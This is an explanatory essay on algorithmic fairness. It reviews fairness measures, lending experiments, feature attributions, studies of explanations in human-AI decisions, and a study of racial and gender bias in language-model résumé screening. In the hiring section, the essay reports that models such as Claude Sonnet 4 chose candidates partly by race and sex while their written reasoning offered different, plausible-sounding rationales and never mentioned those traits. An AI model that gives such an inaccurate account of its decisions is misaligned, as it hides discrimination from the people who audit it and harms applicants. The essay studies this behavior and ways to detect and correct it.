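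Corbett-Davies and Goel generally prefer a single threshold like this one, set by weighing costs and benefits. If preventing a crime is worth b and detaining someone costs c, a court should detain a defendant whose risk is at least c / b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the threshold is 50%. To equalize error rates, the court would have to release some people above the threshold or detain some below it, depending on their group.

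They don't think calibration guarantees fairness either. Suppose half the residents of a neighborhood have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and the other half have a 30% chance. A lender that considers only the neighborhood gives everyone a score of 60%. The scores are calibrated, since 60% of residents would repay, but if the lender requires a score of 70%, it would refuse everyone, including the residents with a 90% chance of repaying. A lender could deliberately score people this way to avoid lending to a minority.

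Error rates would also be useful in this example, because the lender's false negative rate in the neighborhood would be 100%, which should make an auditor ask what information the lender had ignored. A single threshold is only as fair as the risk estimates behind it. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a faulty label can distort those estimates, and that different thresholds may be justified if, for example, detention does more harm in some communities than in others.

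In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most fairness measures reflect the interests of the decision-maker. Kasy imagines a company that promotes the employees whom an algorithm expects to add most to profits. The company passes over two Black employees who might be less available outside regular hours, one because she is likely to have children and the other because he is likely to care for elderly relatives. An economist concludes that the system is unbiased because it maximizes profits. Kasy thinks the economist is addressing the wrong question by ignoring how the decisions affect the employees.

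Kasy supports this criticism with a proof. As a company's decisions approach those it would make with perfect knowledge, the differences in error rates and predictive values between groups shrink toward zero, and the measures stop conflicting. The inequality between the groups remains, since even a lender with perfect foresight would refuse 20% of group A and 40% of group B. Real lenders are far from perfect foresight, so for them the measures still conflict.

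Statistical parity would rule out that result, but it does not guarantee equal welfare either. Suppose a job raises anyone's welfare by one unit, and members of a disadvantaged group start one unit below everyone else. If the employer hires the same share of each group, the gap in average welfare is still one unit. Equal approval rates can even harm borrowers. In the earlier example, many of the extra loans needed to reach statistical parity would end in default, which can leave borrowers with fees and damaged credit.

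Kasy would instead estimate how each policy affects people's welfare and give more weight to gains for those who are worse off. Gans similarly favors making predictions as accurate as possible, then setting a separate threshold for each group according to openly stated weights. If the threshold for group A is 72% and benefits to group B count 1.2 times as much, the threshold for group B is 72 / 1.2 = 60%.

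This makes the purpose of a policy explicit, but it requires difficult choices. Kasy acknowledges that someone has to decide whose welfare counts, how to measure it and how much weight each person gets. It also takes more data. An auditor can count approvals from a lender's records, but has to follow people for years to learn how a loan affected them.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still have used it to help decide whether to jail people for crimes they had not committed. Narayanan cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that, in Stevenson and Mayson's view, no existing tool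 can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. That objection would still apply to a tool with equal error rates across racial groups.

Statistical parity and equalized odds also do not show that a tool works. An employer that chose applicants by flipping a coin would satisfy both. Narayanan describes a video interview tool that gave the same recording a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. He notes that vendors of such tools advertise their bias audits but, to his knowledge, have not allowed independent tests of whether the tools predict job performance.

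The effects of a score also depend on the people who use it, so an audit of the scores alone can miss unequal effects. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did.

Narayanan thinks a difference in error rates can be a warning that the whole system discriminates, but that developers should not treat equal error rates as a condition to satisfy. He also credits scrutiny of disparities with getting some companies and governments to fix their systems. His criticism applies more strongly to people who treat a passed test as proof of justice than to auditors who use the test to decide what to investigate.

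### Whether rules and inspection avoid the choice

A lender that follows explicit rules does not have to name a fairness measure, but its decisions still have error rates and predictive values in each group. If base rates differ between groups, the impossibility results apply to its decisions too. Supporters of rules can reply that they promised the same criteria for everyone, not equal statistics. That position is consistent, but the criteria they choose still affect which statistics are equal.

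A state that requires risk scores to ignore sex gives up scores that mean the same for women and men, even if calibration isn't part of its rule. The version of COMPAS used in Broward County, for example, ignored sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5, so ignoring sex made women look more dangerous than they were. ProPublica noted that the developer offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court upheld the practice in 2016 because it made the predictions more accurate.

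*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), the longer version of that paper, divides fairness definitions into two broad families, those that limit the influence of protected characteristics and those that limit disparities. On this view, a rule about inputs is itself a definition of fairness.

Inspection can find some faults that are wrong under any definition of fairness. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* reports an attempt to reconstruct parts of the secret COMPAS formula from public data. It disputes some of ProPublica's claims about the formula's contents and suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated. A defendant who spends extra time in jail because of a data entry error has grounds for complaint, whatever the error rates are for other people. Inspectors can also find faulty labels and missing information,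 and correcting these may bring groups' recorded base rates closer together or make predictions more accurate.

An inspector checking whether a model treats groups fairly has to choose what to compare. In the health care study, Obermeyer and colleagues compared how ill Black and white patients were at the same score, which amounts to testing calibration with illness instead of cost as the outcome. They could instead have compared the share of each group's very sick patients that the algorithm selected, which is closer to equal opportunity. If the groups have different rates of illness, an algorithm could pass one test and fail the other.

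Narayanan points out that traditional offices seldom state their values in advance. Officials work them out as they compare particular policies, and staff who handle individual cases use their discretion. An automated system needs a stated goal before it can run, and if officials don't provide one, the programmers may choose whatever is easiest to build. A lender's published target is still open to dispute, but it lets an applicant from group B see which errors the lender chose to equalize and argue for equalizing others.

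## How the approaches compare in lending experiments

Choosing which errors to equalize requires a value judgment, but researchers can measure how much an approach narrows the gap between groups and how much it reduces accuracy. Gillis measured these effects for rules on inputs, using a simulated mortgage lender. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024) compared a rule that permits only simple models with a form of inspection that permits complicated ones.

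### A simulated mortgage lender

Gillis used the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's records of mortgage applications, which contain more than 40 facts about each applicant and loan, along with the applicant's race. The records do not show who later defaulted, so Gillis simulated defaults by fitting a model that predicted which applications lenders had rejected, then adjusting the results to match published default rates. Gillis then trained a learning algorithm on 2,000 applicants and used it to predict the risk of default for another 2,000. For most tests, the algorithm was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

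The simulated lender did not use race, yet it rated a larger share of white applicants as low-risk, and the median risk was higher for minority applicants. Gillis then removed the ten inputs most closely correlated with race, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap narrowed partly because the lender had less information and so could distinguish less between any two borrowers.

### What the permitted inputs reveal

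Gillis tested how much the permitted inputs reveal by training models to predict protected characteristics from everything else in the records. She measured their success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random person who has a trait above a random person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the median for the Boston area, and 0.90 for marital status.

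Gillis found that credit inputs predicted whether an applicant was Black better than zip codes did at nearly every cutoff. The AUC was 0.86 for credit inputs and 0.79 for zip codes. One sentence in the article attributes the higher figure to zip codes, but this contradicts the rest of the text and is probably a mistake.

Credit inputs can do better because weak clues add up. Suppose group B makes up 20% of applicants, so the odds that a given applicant belongs to it are 1 to 4. Now take five facts, each twice as common in group B as in group A and otherwise unrelated to one another. For an applicant with all five, the odds are

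(1/4) × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

or 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Living in a zip code where 60% of applicants belong to group B gives a probability of only 60%. A regulator who banned the zip code and checked the other inputs one by one would leave the stronger clue in place.

These tests show that the information is available, not that a lender's model uses it. Race may help predict default only because it stands in for something the lender cannot see, such as wealth, and race would be less useful to a model with better data on wealth. But age may affect a borrower's future income directly, in which case more data only makes it easier for the model to reconstruct age. Gillis expects that removing such a trait from the inputs could eventually make no difference to the predictions.

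### When leaving out race widens the gap

Leaving out race can even increase the difference between groups. Gillis shows this with the invented example of the lender that uses college attendance as a substitute for ability, not with the Boston data.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people. In both groups, half have high ability and a 5% risk of default, and half have low ability and a 20% risk, so the average risk is 12.5%. Everyone with high ability in group A went to college, but discrimination in admissions kept out half of those in group B. Nobody with low ability went.

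| | Actual risk | Predicted without race | Predicted with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, college (500 people) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Group A, no college (500) | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| Group B, college (250) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Group B, no college (750) | 15% | 17% | 15% |
| Average for group A | 12.5% | 11% | 12.5% |
| Average for group B | 12.5% | 14% | 12.5% |

Without race as an input, the model has to give the same risk to all 1,250 people who did not attend college. Its estimate of 17% is too high for those in group B, a third of whom have high ability, and too low for those in group A. As a result, the average estimated risk is 3 percentage points higher for group B, even though the two groups are equally likely to repay.

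Including race does not always help. In one of Gillis's tests, an algorithm that could use race predicted a lower risk for white borrowers because they were white. She concludes that nobody can tell in advance whether excluding a protected characteristic will widen or narrow a gap. US law also probably would not let a lender use race, even to narrow a gap.

Supporters of rules can reasonably accept the 3-point gap if they believe that race should never affect what an individual pays. Their goal is equal treatment for people with the same record, not equal averages. In the college example, the model that uses race fails to meet that goal, because it rates a person in group A who did not attend college as riskier than a person in group B with an identical record.

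This reply becomes weaker as the other inputs reveal more about race. If they revealed race perfectly, no two applicants of different races would have the same record, so the promise would protect nobody. The Boston inputs reveal less than that, but they are mostly traditional ones. Lenders that also use data on shopping habits or social media have more information that could reveal race.

### What a short list of inputs costs

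Restricting a model to a list of approved inputs gives it less information about race, but also about risk. Gillis tested a list with only income, debt-to-income ratio and the characteristics of the loan. The predictions became less accurate and moved closer to the average, so a lender that used them would charge safe borrowers too much and risky ones too little.

Gillis is most concerned about people whom a traditional list would exclude. In 2010, about 11% of US adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had a record that a standard scoring model could not use. Newer methods might widen access to credit. In Upstart's comparison with traditional credit pricing, its model approved 27% more applicants, and average interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower.

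Better prediction does not benefit every group equally, though. It separates borrowers more finely, which can turn small differences between groups into larger differences in price. Gillis cites a study in which Andreas Fuster and colleagues predicted that machine learning in lending would slightly narrow racial gaps in acceptance but widen gaps in interest rates, with Black and Hispanic borrowers paying more.

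The defaults in Gillis's experiments are simulated and reflect lenders' decisions to reject applications. If lenders treated minority applicants unfairly, some of that unfairness would appear in the simulation as a higher risk of default. Gillis warns readers not to treat the default rates as real. The size of the racial gap and the loss of accuracy from a shorter list are therefore only illustrations. The tests of how well the inputs predict age, marital status and race are more reliable because they do not use the defaults.

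### A regulator who sees only a summary

Blattner and colleagues used records of real defaults to study what a regulator should do about a model that is too complicated to read. The regulator could require lenders to use simple models, or allow complicated ones and control them through a short description of how they behave.

In their mathematical model, the lender cares only about accuracy. Let f(x) be the score of a borrower with inputs x, and let y be 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not. The lender chooses f to make the average of (y − f(x))², the squared error, as small as possible. The regulator also dislikes differences between the groups:

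regulator's cost = average squared error + λ × (average score in group A − average score in group B)

Group A is the majority, and λ sets how much the regulator cares about the gap.

The regulator sees the linear formula that comes closest to the model's scores using only a few inputs, which works like a crude feature attribution. The regulator sets the formula's weights, and the lender may choose everything else. The lender's best response is to adopt the required weights and leave the rest of its preferred model unchanged.

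The choice of inputs for the description matters a good deal. Suppose a lender uses the formula

score = 0.70 − 0.30 × past default + 0.10 × old account

where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Past defaults are equally common in both groups, but 70% of group A and only 30% of group B have an old account, so the average score is 4 points (0.04) lower in group B. A description with room for one input would normally report past defaults, because they account for most of the variation in scores. Changing their weight would not affect the gap. If the description reported old accounts instead, the regulator could reduce their weight from 0.10 to 0.02. The gap would fall to 0.8 points, and the lender could still use past defaults as before.

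Blattner and colleagues call the first kind of description "agnostic" and the second "targeted". They also prove when a regulator should allow complicated models at all. Let L be the model that the lender would choose and R the one that the regulator would choose. For any function, let "error" mean the squared error that remains when the best short formula tries to reproduce it. The regulator does better by allowing complicated models if

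error(L − R) < error(R)

The left side measures how badly a short formula captures the disagreement between lender and regulator, and the right side how badly a simple model would replace the regulator's ideal one. Requiring simplicity is therefore best only if the disagreement is harder to summarize than the ideal model. This could happen if the regulator cared a lot about the gap and a few inputs could not predict group membership well, or if a simple model came very close to the ideal.

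When the disagreement is about group differences, the regulator's ideal model is

R(x) = L(x) − k × (a(x) − a)

Here a(x) is the share of group A among borrowers with inputs x, a is group A's share of all borrowers, and k grows with λ. The regulator wants higher scores for people whose records are more typical of group B. The most useful description therefore consists of the inputs that best predict group membership. An input rule might ban these proxies, but here the regulator uses them to find and limit the gap.

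If the regulator can observe group membership directly, the best description is even simpler because it needs only the average score in each group. The regulator can set those averages and leave the rest of the model alone. Inspecting the model is then much the same as testing its outcomes.

### The test on credit-bureau records

Blattner and colleagues tested these ideas on about 300,000 US credit-bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The files contained 518 inputs and showed whether each person had defaulted within two years. The researchers trained their models on 80% of the files and tested them on the rest. They used names and addresses to estimate who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority.

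The complicated model used boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each one corrects the errors of those before it. The simple model was a straight-line formula. Both the simple model and the descriptions used five inputs. The researchers counted borrowers as approved if their predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. Each gap in the table is the majority's figure minus the minority's.

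| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complicated model, unregulated | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| With an agnostic description | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| With a targeted description | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Lender's preferred simple model | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Regulator's preferred simple model | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |
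| Regulator's preferred complicated model | −2.3 | 0.9 | 0.1077 |

The targeted description nearly closed the approval gap, and the model still predicted better than either simple model. (According to the paper's introduction, the simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point, but in the detailed results, gaps of 1.8 or 1.0 points remained.) In the last row, the model itself minimizes the regulator's cost. It nearly eliminated the gap in average scores and still predicted better than the simple models, but it approved minority borrowers more often than others.

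The agnostic description mostly used signs of past trouble with debt, such as the share of a person's loans with a late payment. The targeted one included the average credit card limit and other inputs that reflect how people use credit and how much they can get. Those inputs differed more between the groups. Blattner and colleagues also tested the case of a regulator who worried about defaults in a recession. In that case the two descriptions worked about equally well, because both used signs of past trouble.

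Giving everyone the same average score would produce a squared error of about 0.130. The unregulated complicated model reduces that error by 28%, the version regulated through a targeted description by about 21%, and the lender's simple model by 15%. Regulation therefore removes more than half of the complicated model's advantage in accuracy over the simple model.

The simple model was also a weak point of comparison. A straight-line formula with all 518 inputs had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the boosted trees, so most of the simple model's disadvantage came from having only five inputs. A commercial credit score used alone had an error of 0.1031, the same as the complicated model with a targeted description. Few people could understand a formula with 518 inputs, and a credit score itself comes from a formula with many parts. But the results do not rule out Rudin's claim that a carefully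 built readable model can match a complicated one. They show that using very few inputs can make predictions less accurate, which supports Gillis's concern with evidence from real defaults.

The near-zero approval gap also depends on the 85% cutoff. Average scores still differed by 4.0 points, so a lender with another cutoff, or one that used the scores to set interest rates, might treat the groups quite differently.

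The experiment also assumes an unusually capable regulator. To decide which weights to impose, the regulator had to build its own ideal model from the same kind of data, along with an estimate of each borrower's group. A regulator with that model and data could compare group averages directly. A targeted description would be more useful to a regulator that had such data for research but could not find out the race of each lender's applicants.

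### Whether fairness must cost accuracy

*The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, a draft conference paper (Cofone, 2025), argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, though many people assume that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. It quotes a 2023 call for proposals in which the US defense research agency DARPA referred to "well-studied trade-offs between accuracy and fairness of AI models".

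The credit-card test supports part of the common view. The unregulated model had the lowest error, and every model with a smaller gap was less accurate. This is expected because a developer who has already found the most accurate model cannot make it more accurate by adding a requirement.

However, most lenders have not found the most accurate model. A lender that replaced the five-input model with the complicated one and a targeted description would gain accuracy and narrow the approval gap. Restricting inputs can make both worse, as in the college example, where removing race made the model less accurate and created a gap that should not have existed. There may be room for improvement even among models of similar accuracy, as Hays and colleagues' retraining experiments showed in 2025.

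Cofone mainly argues that a model's accuracy is always measured against a chosen label. An employer that wants people who will do the job well might train a model to find applicants who resemble its current staff. If past hiring was biased, a change that makes the model worse at finding similar people could make it better at finding good employees. The hospital algorithm is a real example. A similar model that predicted illness instead of cost was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones.

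The same can happen in lending. Suppose that 100 people in group B count as defaulters only because the lender gives a month's grace to late payers in group A but not in group B. A model that approves all 100 makes 100 errors according to the records, but none by the standard used for group A. But this argument depends on evidence that the label is wrong. If Blattner and colleagues' records of default are equally reliable for both groups, the loss of accuracy in their test is real, and lenders or borrowers have to bear it.

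Cofone also argues that fairness and accuracy cannot conflict under measures such as equalized odds and predictive parity, because these measures compare how accurate a model is for each group. This argument is less convincing, because a lender can equalize error rates by making more mistakes about the group it previously judged more accurately. In Hardt, Price and Srebro's estimates, equalized odds also reduced a lender's profit.

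## Whether inspection finds and corrects the unfairness that matters

The regulator in Blattner and colleagues' experiment had good data and could choose the most useful description of the model. Most inspectors must use whatever explanation they can get, such as a feature attribution or a few sentences that a language model writes about its own decision. Such an explanation helps only if it is reliable and its readers recognize the unfairness it reveals.

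### When attributions differ

Two sound methods can divide the same score differently among a model's inputs. The Shapley value compares a model's results with and without each input, but most models cannot run with an input missing, so the inspector must fill in a value. One method takes values from other applicants at random, while another takes them only from applicants who match the person on the inputs already known. Mougan Navarro describes the first kind of calculation as "true to the model" and the second as "true to the data".

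Suppose half of a lender's applicants are women, who have all lived at their address for 4 years, and half are men, who have all lived at theirs for 8. The lender records sex, but its formula ignores it:

score = 50 + 2 × years at current address

A woman scores 58, which is 4 points below the average of 62.

| Input | Contribution, using random applicants | Contribution, using matching applicants |
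|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0 | −2 |
| Years at current address | −4 | −2 |

Under the first method, learning that the applicant is a woman changes nothing. Under the second, learning this implies that she has lived at her address for 4 years. Sex then accounts for the whole difference if it is considered first and for none of it if it is considered second, which averages to 2 points. The first method shows what the formula uses, and the second shows what a person's sex reveals about her score. A lender accused of using sex would prefer to cite the first, while an inspector looking for proxies would need the second.

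Methods often agree on real data, as most of the five did in Amri-Jouidel and colleagues' tests. But an inspector who uses only one method can't know whether it agrees with most of the others.

### What a low attribution can show

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles that connect explanations with fairness and sorted their claims into seven types. Some authors simply claim that explanations make AI fair. Others expect explanations to help people measure unfairness, trace its causes, correct it, judge it or apply their own idea of fairness, or to make people feel that a system is fair. The survey found that many of these claims were vague, lacked a moral justification for the kind of fairness pursued, or overstated what the methods could do.

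Deck and colleagues point out that a low attribution for a protected characteristic is neither necessary nor sufficient for groups to get equal results. Treating it as proof of equal results is a common mistake. In the example above, the first method gives sex an attribution of zero, yet men score 8 points more than women. Conversely, a lender that reached statistical parity by setting a lower threshold for group B would give group membership a large influence on its decisions.

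Removing an input with a high attribution can also do harm, as in Gillis's college example. A hate speech detector may work better and more fairly if it accounts for which group is targeted, because people use different words to attack different groups.

Attributions seem better suited to judging whether a procedure is fair, but they answer only part of that question too. The survey cites Leventhal, a researcher on fairness in organizations, who lists six requirements for a fair procedure. It should be consistent, accurate, ethical, representative of the people it affects, free of bias and open to correction. An attribution may help with bias, but it doesn't give a rejected applicant anyone to appeal to. Explanations can also be made to mislead an auditor.

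Deck, Schomäcker and Speith (2024), in *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness*, identified eight fairness aims and discussed how explanations could help with each at different stages of a system's life. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, argues that explanations produced after the fact cannot reliably certify a model's fairness when the inspector has only black-box access. It also treats the fairness of explanations as a separate subject. For example, a lender's decisions could satisfy equalized odds while its explanations were less accurate for group B than for group A.

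### Whether explanations help people notice discrimination

Many organizations leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help people do this. Each of the 350 participants, all in the United States, judged whether 20 loan applicants would repay on time. They saw a few facts about each applicant, such as occupation and loan size, and a model's prediction. Some also saw a chart of how much each fact contributed to the prediction.

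The loans were real, but the researchers invented each borrower's sex and university. They arranged the data so that 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time, and assigned some of the women to women's colleges. One version of the model used sex directly, and another used the university as a proxy for sex. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay.

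The table compares participants who saw the charts with those who did not, before the researchers had mentioned bias.

| Effect of the charts | Model used sex | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, on a five-point scale | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of women accepted | −13 points | −7 points |
| Share of men accepted | −4 points (not significant) | No change |

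The charts helped people notice direct discrimination but not discrimination through a proxy. In both cases, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women, even when they recognized the model was unfair. One participant dismissed an applicant from a women's college because she "didn't go to a good college". Goyal, Baumler and colleagues suggest that the charts may have helped people justify the model's predictions instead of questioning them.

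The participants' accuracy increased, because women in the invented data did repay less often. The researchers judged the decisions by statistical parity. Someone who thought those repayment rates were a legitimate basis for lending might not consider the lower acceptance rate unfair. But when the model used sex directly, people who saw the charts also turned down more applicants who would have repaid.

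After participants had reviewed ten applicants, the researchers told everyone about the gap in the model's predictions. They also told some of those in the university version which colleges were linked to women. Among people given both pieces of information, the share of women accepted rose by 10 points with the charts and by 8 points without them. The group without charts was smaller and its change was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that the charts made the information more useful. Some people were unmoved, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

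People can also make fairer decisions by one measure without getting better at spotting a model's mistakes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. A model recommended an answer each time and was right in eight cases. Its six mistakes followed stereotypes, as it labeled three women professors as teachers and three male schoolteachers as professors.

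One group of participants saw no explanation. Another saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words related to gender, such as "husband" and "wife". All three groups saw the same recommendations. Accuracy was 59.5% with no explanation, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Accepting every recommendation would have given 57.1% accuracy.

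Gallaga's university news article *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw gendered words overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words. They rejected correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. Since the model's recommendations mostly followed stereotypes, rejecting more of them narrowed the difference in error rates between men and women. With job-related words, the difference grew. The participants who saw gendered words had mostly exchanged one set of mistakes for another, so the smaller difference alone doesn't show that the gendered explanations helped.

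### Instructions against bias in hiring

An employer that uses a language model to screen résumés may instruct it to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how well this works. They gave language models real résumés of information technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and left the qualifications unchanged. They measured bias as the difference between groups in the share of candidates the model would interview.

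Each test included one of four instructions:

- a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a longer warning against favoring or disfavoring any group
- a request to check for hidden assumptions
- a detailed statement about equal opportunity

Because no test left the instructions out, the experiment measured how much bias remained despite them, not how much they removed.

With a simple prompt, the average racial gap was less than 2 percentage points for every model. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates 6 to 9 points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. They also tended to favor women over men, usually by less. Gaps of similar size remained when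 the researchers removed Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

No instruction worked best for every model. With the brief legal reminder, the racial gap was 1.3 points for GPT-4o and 11.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Small changes to the task also affected the gap. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the average racial gap was below 4 points for each model. The gaps rose to between 4.6 and 7.8 points when the researchers also told the models to accept only about the top 10% of candidates.

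An employer could therefore have tested a biased system with a simple prompt, approved it and used it. The experiment did not cover a full hiring process, though, and most of its prompts had no detailed job description. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Editing a model's internal workings

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias from the activations of four models whose weights are public. Activations are the lists of numbers that represent a text at each layer of a model. They ran the models on invented decisions about people whose race and sex were clear from the text, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages for Black and white people gave a direction along which the two groups differ. They scaled it to allow for how much each number normally varies, and found a second direction for sex in the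 same way.

The edit moves every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along this line. Let v be an activation, u the direction with its length set to 1, and b the midpoint. The edited activation is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The product v · u gives the activation's position on the line. If the two groups' averages are at 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves back by 1.5 and one at 3 moves forward by 1, so both end up at 4. The rest of each activation stays the same. The researchers made this change at every layer, for every piece of text the model processed. A simpler edit, which set the position to zero, badly damaged some of the models.

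The table shows the results with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means the model favored Black candidates. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam the researchers used to check general ability.

| Model | Racial gap, simple prompt | Racial gap, realistic prompt | Racial gap after the edit | Share of candidates accepted, before and after the edit | Change in MMLU score |
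|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7% → 32.9% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1% → 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5% → 67.0% | −3.7 |

The edit nearly eliminated the average racial gap in all four models. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network. Before the edit, Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B each favored candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory by an average of 7.6 points. Afterward, Mistral Small favored the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 1.0 points and Gemma-3 12B favored them by 2.1. These colleges differ in more than race, but the researchers had derived the edit from a separate set of texts about race and sex, so its effect suggests that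 race accounted for a large part of the original gap.

The averages make the edit look more consistent than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, the edited Gemma-3 12B favored women by 5.4 points, up from 3.6 before the edit. Its general ability also fell the most, and it accepted far more candidates overall. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to choose among those candidates in some other way, which could introduce a new disparity.

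An earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, was less successful. Removing information about race from two smaller models reduced bias by about half, and the edit did not work as well on differently worded prompts. Either kind of edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses a commercial model through its provider's website can't make one itself.

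### Written reasoning that leaves out race and sex

Reading a language model's written reasons seems to be an easier form of inspection, but those reasons may not include everything that influenced the answer. Karvonen and Marks searched the commercial models' written reasoning for references to race or gender in tests where interview rates differed significantly, first by keyword and then by having GPT-4o review the text. Neither method found a case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason.

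The researchers looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In one test, it chose Black candidates more often than white candidates, and women more often than men, by 10 to 11 percentage points. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns changed the decision, but the reasoning never acknowledged race or gender. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams, reasoning that her government experience was transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly in government and the military.

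A different name can change a borderline decision for reasons unrelated to race or sex, so not all 63 cases necessarily involve discrimination. But the overall gaps show that race and sex affected some of them. Someone who read only Todd Baker's rejection would have seen a plausible judgment about his experience and needed the other version of the résumé to see the problem.

The researchers think written reasoning may be more informative when a model can't solve a problem without working through the steps. Screening a résumé does not require that, and a model can easily produce plausible reasons for either answer. In an exploratory test, they found signs that models represented race or gender internally but did not mention it in their written reasoning. But they examined only a few models and warned that their analytical choices could have exaggerated the pattern.

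### What inspection adds to outcome tests

The hiring experiment depended on outcome tests. Karvonen and Marks compared interview rates both to find the bias and to decide whether their edit had worked. They also tried to use models' internals to predict which models would become biased in realistic settings. The results were suggestive, but the researchers could not consistently predict which instructions would fail.

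Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test that starts with a presumption, such as that the developer has complied with the law, and puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it. A large difference in how a model treats otherwise identical résumés could overcome that presumption, but finding that the model represents race internally usually could not, because the model may not use that representation.

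Inspection is most useful once a test has revealed a gap. In the health care case, examining the label revealed the cause of the gap and a possible repair. In the hiring experiment, the edit removed most of a bias that written instructions had left in place. Inspection may also help in untested situations, since employers can't try every combination of job, company and instruction. The edit carried over from invented decisions to real résumés and from names to colleges.

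Whether the edited models were fair still depends on the measure of fairness. Equal interview rates for identical résumés show that a name no longer matters much on average, but rates may still differ among real applicants, whose schooling and work experience may vary by group. The researchers also had no record of who would have done the job well, so they could not compare error rates or tell whether the edited models chose better candidates.

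## What audits of hiring and advertising systems have found

An auditor needs records of a hiring system's decisions and of applicants' groups to learn how the system treats real applicants, not just matched résumés. Companies seldom release either. One exception is pymetrics, a vendor whose hiring tools screened millions of applicants. New York City has tried to make more results public with a law that requires bias audits of hiring tools. Campaigners have used an ordinary advertiser's account to test Facebook's job advertising from outside the company.

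### The steps of an audit

An auditor first chooses the unit of analysis, the set of decisions within which to compare groups. This can be every decision made with a vendor's tool, all the decisions for one employer, or the decisions for a single job. The federal guidelines that the EEOC voted to rescind in December 2026 compared groups job by job.

The auditor then needs to know each applicant's race and sex. Many applicants decline to give these, so the auditor has to leave them out or estimate their group from other information. After that, calculating selection rates and impact ratios is simple. If a tool recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 18 of 40 Black applicants for a job, the selection rates are 60% and 45%, and the impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

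With so few applicants, the gap could be due to chance. A common test divides it by its standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

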